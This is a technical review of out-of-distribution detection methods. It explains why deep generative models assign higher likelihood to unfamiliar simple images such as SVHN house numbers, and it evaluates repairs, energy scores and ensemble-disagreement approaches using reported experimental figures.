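In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They ran a second test with greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) as the familiar set and handwritten digits (MNIST) as the novel one.

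| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

In both cases the model gave the novel images the higher likelihood. The difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Overfitting does not explain this, because even the CIFAR-10 training images, at 3.386 bits per value, were less likely than the house numbers.

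The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so a few odd images were not responsible either. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The model assigned its highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits.

The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. Reversing the detector would therefore fix one case and break the other. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with its own flows, likelihood had an AUROC of 6.3% when CIFAR-10 was familiar and SVHN was novel, and 98.7% when the two were swapped.

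### Why simple images score highly

Most of an image's likelihood depends on its fine detail. If a model uses 3 bits per colour value, a 32×32 colour image takes 9,216 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. Becoming 1% better at predicting colour values would reduce the total by 92 bits per image, about 28 times as much as learning the class perfectly could. This suggests that training gives a model little incentive to learn the class. A new class could still be noticed, since a perfect model could assign any number of bits to something that never occurs in the training data.

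Nalisnick and colleagues found that a simple statistic, the variance of the pixels, accounts for much of the SVHN result. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less around them. To see the consequences, the researchers took a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere and approximated its log density by a quadratic curve around the shared average. This gave

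$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p_\theta]\approx\frac{12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. Each $\alpha$ depends on the network's weights, but its square cannot be negative, so SVHN has the higher likelihood whatever weights the training finds. The approximation is crude, but it implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and the researchers found that it did for both datasets. A detector that treats low likelihood as novelty would therefore rate a washed-out photograph of a dog as more familiar than the original.

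Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. For images from any source $Q$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q).$$

A novelty detector needs the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how badly the model $P_\theta$ fits $Q$. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how unpredictable the images from $Q$ are, whether or not they are familiar. Suppose the familiar images have an entropy of 10,000 bits and the model fits them perfectly, while the novel images have an entropy of 7,000 bits. The novel images will then have a higher average log-probability unless their divergence from the model is at least 3,000 bits.

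The design of flows may also contribute. Studies in 2020 by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues and by Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues found that flows concentrate on local relations between pixels (cited in Kamkari et al. and in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem), and nearly all images share such relations. A flow that has learned from images of animals and vehicles that neighbouring pixels tend to match will assign even higher probability to the smooth surfaces around a house number. But this can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNNs, VAEs and diffusion models have the same problem.

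Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point instead to the model's single Gaussian. A continuous, invertible function cannot turn one connected region into two separate ones, so a flow trained on two clusters leaves some density outside both. They replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture that had one component per cluster and trained the model on only the trousers and trainers from Fashion-MNIST. The average negative log-likelihood that Glow gave to MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680. The method needs class labels or a clustering algorithm to assign training images to components, and they used only small subsets of the data because the full sets would require many components. Their novel images came from MNIST and SVHN, so they did not test a new kind of clothing.

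### High density with little probability

A second puzzle is that a CIFAR-10 model never generates images of house numbers, even though it gives them such a high density.

The standard Gaussian shows how this can happen. In 1,000 dimensions, its densest point is the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6. Practically every sample lies between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is $e^{500}$ times the density at a distance of 31.6, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Images of a single colour may likewise have a very high density even though they look nothing like what the model would generate.

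Kamkari and colleagues explain the house numbers by their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary and still belong to the same set. Simple images have fewer such directions. In one of their examples, a model in three dimensions puts nearly all of its probability on a thin sheet and a tiny share $\delta$ on a distant needle. The sheet has spread $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller spread $\varepsilon$ in the third, while the needle has spread $\sigma$ in only one direction. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

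$$\frac{p_\theta(\text{needle})}{p_\theta(\text{sheet})}\approx\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the needle is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet but supplies only one sample in a million. On this account, the house numbers are on the needle. The explanation also fits the direction of the effect. If the novel images had more dimensions than the familiar ones, they could only have a high density over a large volume, so the model would start to generate them.

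### The best model is not the best detector

A better generative model is not always a better novelty detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data come from $N(0,1)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data come from $N(2,1)$. The detector scores each input by its density under a model $N(\mu,1)$. At $\mu=0$ the model fits the familiar data perfectly, but the detector gives −2 and +2 the same score, although novel inputs are nearly always positive. Its AUROC is 85.5%. Moving the centre to −1 makes the fit worse but raises the AUROC to 91.9%, and the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1% as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity.

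A detector needs to compare two densities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is novel are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{novel})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. If the novel data came from $N(-2,1)$ instead, moving the centre to the left would be disastrous. Nothing in the familiar data indicates which way to move it.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one component per class, to the features of a network trained on ImageNet-1K. Then they made the model steadily worse by replacing the measured shape of the components with a sphere. Detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, improved at every step. This is one of the few density experiments that tested new classes without also making the images look obviously different, though it modelled the density of a classifier's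 features rather than of pixels.

They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and used CIFAR-10 as the novel images. The flows that fit CelebA worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse. The Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator trained on ImageNet-1K, was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could accurately restore noisy textures even though it had never been trained on that collection.

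### The same objects in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection: density depends on how you write the data down. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides $s$ of up to 10 cm, and the density of side lengths is $s/50$. An 8 cm cube then has four times the density of a 2 cm cube. If the factory records volumes instead, the density becomes $1/(150s)$, and the 2 cm cube has four times the density of the 8 cm one. If it records the area of a face, all cubes have the same density. The cubes are the same in each case, and each measurement can be calculated from the others.

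The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates $f$ is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Le Lan and Dinh think an ideal detector should give the same result however the information is recorded, just as an ideal classifier would still recognise a dog in another image format.

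Two theorems apply to data whose density is above zero everywhere in a convex space. Under the first, for almost any continuous positive score $s(x)$, there is a change of coordinates that makes the density at every point equal to that score. The construction stretches a single coordinate by $p_X(x)/s(x)$. The second theorem holds in two or more dimensions and requires the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, to stay exactly the same. Even then, for any two points, some change of coordinates swaps their densities. The proof flattens the distribution until it is uniform, twists a small region so that the two points swap places, and then undoes the flattening. So even if we know that a flow maps familiar data to a Gaussian, we can't tell from that alone which inputs end up near its centre.

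Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values already depend on somewhat arbitrary choices about lenses, sensors, processing and resizing. This is their answer to the objection that these constructions are artificial because nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector. They also construct a distribution of mostly near-black pixels with a few white ones. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the density is lowest at a particular shade of dark grey.

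Another reply is that familiar and novel data do not overlap. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath took this view in 2021 and blamed the paradox on poorly fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. That is true, but the density could still be tiny. If the noise has a spread of one brightness level and two images differ by 50 levels in all 3,072 values, the noise contributes a factor of about $e^{-3{,}840{,}000}$. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not explain why actual models assign higher densities to house numbers or predict that simple images in particular will score highly.

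Kamkari and colleagues also find it plausible that familiar and novel data do not overlap, but they do not think the models fit badly overall. Their flows assigned lower likelihoods even to images the flows had generated themselves than to the simpler novel images. They argue that a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be badly wrong in a region of negligible volume. The case for no overlap is also weaker for subtle novelties than for images of house numbers, since a blocked rain gauge and a working one can both report zero.

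### Reconstruction error on unseen digits

Using reconstruction error to detect novelty does not require estimating a density, but it works only if the network cannot rebuild what it has not seen. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, tested that assumption on handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. It flagged all 100 test images of printed letters. When they retrained it without the digits 2, 3 and 5, it accepted 83 of 100 images of those digits as familiar.

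An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild strokes and curves can presumably also rebuild an unseen digit made of them. A classifier trained on the same seven digits had the opposite weakness. With a threshold on its class probabilities, it accepted only 14 of the unseen digits but 69 of the letters.

Rausch and colleagues then narrowed the middle layer from 50 units to seven, one for each known digit, and adjusted the other layers. This reduced the misses on unseen digits from 83 to 8. They then ran the classifier on both the original image and the reconstruction, and flagged the image if the two labels differed. This caught every unseen digit and every letter, but also flagged 20 of 100 familiar digits. The improvement is large, but the test sets were small and the researchers chose the network's layout by experimenting on the same task. The final version also uses class labels, through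 the classifier.

On harder images, the diffusion model in Yang and colleagues' tests of label blindness stayed close to chance.

### Repairs for likelihood

Most attempts to repair likelihood set out to fix the SVHN result, and their tests reflect that.

Likelihood ratios compare the main model with a background model $r$, using the score $\log p_\theta(x)-\log r(x)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming images cancels on average, leaving only the two divergences:

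$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right]=D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The stretching factor from a change of coordinates also cancels in the ratio, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection does not apply. Choosing $r$ is difficult, however. In the example with $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, the correct background gives the maximum AUROC of 92.1%, but a background of $N(-2,1)$ gives 7.9%. Researchers have trained the background model on randomly altered familiar images or on millions of unrelated ones. To help with a new class, the background model would have to give that class relatively more probability than the main model does.

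Complexity correction uses an ordinary compression format such as PNG as the background. This removes a known bias toward simple images, which compress to small files. But a fox and a dog photographed on the same lawn will produce files of similar size, so the correction itself does not help distinguish them.

Typicality tests flag an input if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. For $N$ inputs, the test accepts the batch if

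$$\left|H(p)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

which means that the average log density is close to the value expected for familiar data. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this correctly rejects the origin. But consider the point where every coordinate is 1. Its distance from the origin is exactly $\sqrt{1000}$, so its density is perfectly typical and the test accepts it. The average of its coordinates is 1, however, while the average for a real sample rarely strays more than 0.1 from zero. Li and colleagues use the contrast between distance and average to argue that typicality always depends on which property you decide to check. A new class whose images are about as detailed as the familiar ones would pass a test based on likelihood.

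Kamkari and colleagues accept an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the Gaussian numbers that the flow turns into an image noticeably changes that image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 6.3% to 93.6%, but on CelebA faces only from 39.1% to 65.5%. These figures somewhat overstate performance because they assume the best pair of thresholds at every point on the curve, which nobody could choose without novel examples. In all eight pairings in the main comparison, the novel images come from a different dataset. The method works by catching images that are too simple, so it has no particular advantage on a new class whose images are as complex as the familiar ones.

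Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect novel images using the whole trajectory of a diffusion model. Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, has the model remove it, and compares each reconstruction with the original by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. A standard outlier detector then takes all these measurements as input. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, DISC's average AUROC was 82.6%, higher than the 75.3% for a diffusion model using reconstruction error alone but lower than the 84.2% for a method based on distance in a classifier's features. The novel images were butterflies, MNIST digits and three altered versions of CIFAR-10, including mirror images. Mirroring an image changes its appearance but not what it depicts, so the average combines results for new meaning and new appearance.

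Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any single score gives some other distributions exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar data. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs by that score will also flag 5% of inputs from those distributions. The proof constructs these distributions by making some familiar inputs more common and others rarer, so it shows that a single score loses information, but not that the score must miss a new class.

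### The 2026 entropy method

The most recent of these repairs changes the entropy directly. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) add random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that seem less familiar. Noise makes an image harder to predict, so its likelihood falls. They extract features with a separate network trained on ImageNet and find the highest similarity $\lambda$ between the new image's features and those of any familiar image. The noise has a spread of $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant.

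They compared their method, called SPEM, with earlier repairs on the same type of flow. The AUROC figures for three of their ten pairings were these, with the familiar set named first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 97.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 34.1% |
| Typicality (entropy) | 88.7% | 36.3% | 96.9% |
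| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 8.7% |
| SPEM | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| SPEM, noise only | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

The older fixes all improved the SVHN result, but complexity correction and the likelihood ratio failed on images of clothes when the model was trained on digits, a case where plain likelihood had worked well. Kamkari and colleagues saw similar drops in performance with flows trained on SVHN.

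In the "noise only" version, Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength. Detection was just as good, so the flow cannot have been using anything in the image. The information came from $\lambda$, which on its own matched or slightly beat SPEM on these pairings. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better than the similarity score.

They did find an advantage when they replaced $\lambda$ with artificial values that separated familiar from novel images only moderately well. With SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, SPEM reached 81.6% and the artificial similarity 75.9%. But plain likelihood reaches 99.7% on that pairing, so adding the noise made the flow's own score much worse. The ten pairings in the main comparison again swap whole datasets, and none pairs CIFAR-10 with the new classes of CIFAR-100, where the familiar and novel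 images would look much more alike.

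## Novelty as uncertainty or disagreement between models

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs should be uncertain about a fox. It might give both labels similar scores. Several classifiers trained on the same photographs might also each strongly favor one label but disagree on which, because the photographs determined how they label cats and dogs but not other inputs. Uncertainty-based detectors look for one of these two signs. They don't estimate how probable an image is, so they don't treat a house number as familiar just because the image is smooth, but they do depend on what the classifier learned from its labels.

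### Energy

MSP cannot tell logits of 1 and 3 from logits of −9 and −7, because only the gap counts. The energy score, proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), also takes account of how large the logits are:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Low energy counts as familiar. The logits 1 and 3 give an energy of −3.1, and −9 and −7 give +6.9, so the detector can now treat the second pair as suspicious. The two scores are closely related, since

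$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k z_k+E(x).$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, and these two effects partly cancel in the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In the paper's example, a network gave a familiar image an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number an MSP of 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy helps most when the novel images look very different from the training images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of novel images. With a single network, energy averaged an AUROC of 88.6% and MSP averaged 84.5%. But on Near-ImageNet-200, one of the nine sets, which contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training ones, energy scored 76.0% and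 MSP 77.6%. This would be expected if a fox's fur and muzzle raise the dog logit, because a higher dog logit lowers the energy and makes the fox look more familiar by either score.

### Unsure which label, or whether any label fits

Softmax probabilities are calculated on the assumption that one of the labels is right. With $n=1$ for a novel input and $n=0$ for a familiar one, a classifier estimates $p(y\mid x,n=0)$, while a detector needs $p(n=1\mid x)$. Uncertainty about the label is therefore different from uncertainty about novelty. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may get 0.5 for each label and still be familiar, while a fox may get 0.95 for dog even though the classifier has no label for foxes.

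Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in large networks. Many photographs in ImageNet-1K show objects from several classes, so more than one label is valid. They used human annotations to identify these photographs and tested whether logit scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes, but the AUROC was only about 60%. These photographs are a deliberately hard subset of the familiar images, so the figure doesn't describe overall performance, but it shows how much of the signal is ordinary ambiguity.

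The opposite error appeared on the "striped" class of close-ups in Textures. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K was highly confident about many of these images, and every logit score that Li and colleagues tried performed near chance. They also trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck", with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. With only two classes, the softmax output is a single number, so no formula applied to it could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

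Across 14 pre-trained models and three novel sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The largest logit, the entropy and the energy also averaged over 60%, so each score accepted most of the novel images. Better models made fewer errors. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83.2% of the new-class images with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. With that larger model, energy accepted 46.9%.

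### Splitting ambiguity from disagreement

If a single network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two animals, this could mean that the picture shows both or that the network has learned nothing relevant to it. Comparing the predictions of several networks can, in principle, distinguish these cases.

Bayesian methods get several models by treating a network's weights, $\theta$, as unknown and working with a distribution of weights that fit the training data (the "posterior"). Researchers can't feasibly compute this distribution exactly for large networks, so they approximate it. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off random units on each run. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights.

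Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from model $m$, and $\bar p$ the average over all $M$ models. The entropy $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

The sum is the expected entropy, which measures how unsure the individual models are on average. Researchers often call it aleatoric uncertainty and interpret it as ambiguity in the input. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right.

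Suppose one model gives cat and dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of $\ln 2=0.69$ nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Each model alone has an entropy of $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.33$, which leaves 0.37 nats of disagreement once rounding is taken into account. Other pairs of answers come out like this:

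| Two models' answers | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

A detector that uses only disagreement between models should accept a photo of a cat and a dog on a sofa, because every model divides its probability between "cat" and "dog" in the same way. This avoids flagging familiar images as novel just because they are ambiguous. The detector still misses a fox that every model confidently labels a dog, because disagreement is zero in that case too.

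### What ensembles gain in tests

Ensembles do detect novelty slightly better than single networks, though apparently not because their members disagree. These are the AUROC figures from Xia and Bouganis for the scores in the split:

| Score | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 78.2% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 79.7% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
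| Ensemble, expected entropy | 79.8% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble, disagreement alone | 77.9% | 82.0% | 83.5% |

Disagreement alone did worse than a single network's entropy. Expected entropy, which leaves disagreement out, did about as well as the total.

This is partly because the total entropy over $K$ classes cannot exceed $\log K$, so disagreement cannot exceed $\log K$ minus the expected entropy. When a strange image makes every network unsure, the expected entropy is high and disagreement must be small. In the last row of the table of pairs, for example, the two models prefer different labels but disagree by only 0.02 nats. The exception, ImageNet-O, fits this account. Its images were chosen because a trained network was confident about them, and disagreement was the best of the scores on that set.

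Xia and Bouganis suggest that the gain comes from averaging. One network will wrongly accept a novel image that another scores as doubtful, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. If so, averaging should improve any decent score. Averaging the energy of all five networks gave the best overall result, a mean of 90.2%, although it reached only 77.6% on Near-ImageNet-200.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for these methods, tests an ensemble of three vision transformers trained on ImageNet, each with its own pre-training run. Compared with a single model, the ensemble raised AUROC from 78.0% to 78.8% and lowered FPR@95 from 63.1% to 61.7% on near-OOD tests. On far-OOD tests, it raised AUROC from 90.8% to 92.1% and lowered FPR@95 from 37.9% to 33.1%. The gain is small where the novel images resemble the familiar ones, and the ensemble takes three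 times the computation.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that diversity among an ensemble's members, however they measured it, contributed nothing meaningful to uncertainty on OOD data. They also found that a single larger network could reproduce the ensemble's benefits.

### Blind spots that every member shares

The members of an ensemble differ because they start from different random weights, but they train on the same labels and photographs and usually share an architecture. If fur and legs are enough to separate dogs from trucks, every member can rely on those features alone and will then call a cat a dog. Long and colleagues' theorem about linear classifiers is a stricter version of this point, because it holds for any starting weights. Even a thousand members would give the same answer for a new class that differs from a known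 one only in directions irrelevant to the labels.

Ensemble members can agree on most pictures even when the classes are new to them. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many different labels a five-member ImageNet ensemble gave to each picture. The average was 1.05 on familiar pictures and 1.23 on OpenImages, whose classes were absent from training. An average of five would mean that no two members ever agreed. The members shared a frozen network and trained only its last two layers, so fully separate networks would probably differ more.

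Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a way to state how much an ensemble can reveal about its own errors. They study models that predict the next piece of text. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their pooled prediction, and $L_0$ the loss that would remain with perfect knowledge. Then

$$\bar L-L_0=(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})+(L_{\text{ens}}-L_0).$$

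The left-hand side is all the error that comes from lack of knowledge. With the right kind of pooling, the first bracket equals the average divergence between the pooled prediction and the members, so it shows up as disagreement. The second bracket is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake that all the members make, and measuring disagreement does not reveal it.

Shared training makes the visible part smaller. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one model part of the way and then continued it several times with the data in different orders, the share of disagreement lost was roughly

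$$0.857\left(\frac bT\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training the members had in common. Branching at the halfway point loses about 63%, and branching with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. Members that differ only in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, disagreed two to four times less again than fully trained branches from the same late checkpoint. Adapters are the cheapest way to get an ensemble from a large model, so the economical ensembles are the ones with the most blind spots in common.

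They tested prediction error, not novelty detection, and some of their results favour ensembles. Disagreement between models could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and music notation, than on ordinary text. But chess notation looks nothing like ordinary prose, so this case is closer to the aeroplane example than to the fox example.

### Less disagreement with more data and larger models

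Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, because fewer settings of the weights still fit it. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it the wrong quantity for detecting novelty. Unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would eliminate epistemic uncertainty about a model's weights, but a photograph of a fox would still be novel.

They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K and learned the three classes with a linear layer. They used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty in that layer alone. As they added training images, the distribution over weights narrowed and detection got worse, until the Bayesian version behaved almost like a single network with its best-fitting weights. They show the decline in plots but do not report numbers for it.

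How far the argument reaches depends on where the novelty lies. Take a linear model with independent features and a noise variance of 1. After $N$ training examples, the variance of the weight on feature $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+N c_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the average squared value of that feature in the training data and $\lambda$ is the strength of the initial assumption that weights are small. With $\lambda=1$ and $N=1000$, a feature with $c_j=1$ has a variance of about 0.001. A feature that was always zero in training has $c_j=0$ and keeps a variance of 1 however much data arrives. So the model stays unsure about an input that sets off an unused feature, and grows sure of one that recombines used features. The fox, with its fur and pointed ears, is mostly the recombining kind.

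Real ensembles don't necessarily follow this formula. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) examined ensembles of simple models with far more random features than training points (200 features and 6 points in one example) and found that the variance among members could differ substantially from the Bayesian variance it is supposed to approximate.

The shrinkage does occur in ordinary networks, however. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers on growing portions of CIFAR-10 and other datasets, using several Bayesian and ensemble methods. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell as a power of the amount of training data. It also fell on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks had trained only on clean ones. A few set-ups broke the pattern, including one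 in which uncertainty rose instead, which combined dropout with a training method that favours flat minima.

Rosso and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is still worth measuring because real datasets are typically too small to make it negligible. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) partly supports them. Its experiments compare networks' predictions with known correct probabilities, and the networks' epistemic error kept falling with more data even after the total loss had levelled off, so networks can still be learning when the loss curve is flat. On very small datasets, though, one network was overconfident and its epistemic uncertainty looked artificially low, so a low estimate can result from too little data as well as from plenty.

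Size has a similar effect, which Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. The paper begins with an example where the cause is certain. Two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9), so the four disagree by 0.37 nats. Pairing each model with one that makes the opposite prediction, and averaging within each pair, gives two pairs that both predict (0.5, 0.5). The disagreement between pairs is then zero, and all 0.37 nats are within them. Kirsch also grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement between groups on SVHN house numbers collapsed and the AUROC slowly declined.

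A wide network might average over many internal sub-networks in the same way. Kirsch found some support for this by training ensembles of progressively wider networks on MNIST digits. As the networks got wider, those within each ensemble disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Switching off different parts of one wide network recovered much of the lost disagreement. Kirsch notes that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

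A detector can still work when disagreement falls. If disagreement halves on both familiar and novel inputs, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. In the MNIST experiment, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothes even rose slightly with width. Falling disagreement is more likely to harm a score that adds disagreement to ambiguity, as total entropy does. More training photographs will not make the cat-and-dog picture less ambiguous, so as disagreement shrinks, the total comes to measure mostly ambiguity.

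Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly disagreement between language models falls as the models grow. It scales as the number of parameters raised to a power between about −0.08 and −0.20, so models ten times larger disagree 17% to 37% less. The errors that the models share fall faster, so disagreement reveals a growing share of what the models don't know. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. It also describes average error on mostly familiar text, which doesn't show much about whether the errors that disagreement misses are the ones on new meanings.

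### Members trained to disagree

If members agree on a fox because nothing in training pushed them apart, one could push them apart deliberately. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains models to give the correct labels on the training data and different labels on a separate set of unlabelled OOD images. For two models, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big),$$

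where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the class the first one prefers. If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.20. The only way to satisfy both demands should be to find different cues that fit the training labels equally well, such as fur for one model and ear shape for the other. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses a similar idea for another purpose: it trains several output layers to disagree on unlabelled images and then keeps the one that a few extra labels show to be best.

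*Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that there is an easier way to satisfy both demands. If the two sets of images are easy to tell apart, the models can learn to recognise which set an image came from and disagree only on the OOD set, without learning any new cue about the classes. Differences in resolution or cropping are enough to tell collections apart, so the choice of unlabelled images matters a great deal.

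Rubinstein and colleagues removed the need for a separate set by making members disagree on the training images that the ensemble found hardest. In one version, five members gave an average of 1.36 different labels to each familiar ImageNet picture, compared with 4.11 for the novel pictures in OpenImages and 4.68 for those in iNaturalist. A detector needs a gap like this, but the researchers picked this version because it detected those two novel sets best, and picking it that way would require novel examples. In the version they picked for detecting corrupted photographs, the members gave five different labels to practically every picture, including familiar ones. Disagreement can also increase because the members get worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded their language models for diversity, the models disagreed more, but each model's predictions got worse by enough to cancel most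 of the benefit.

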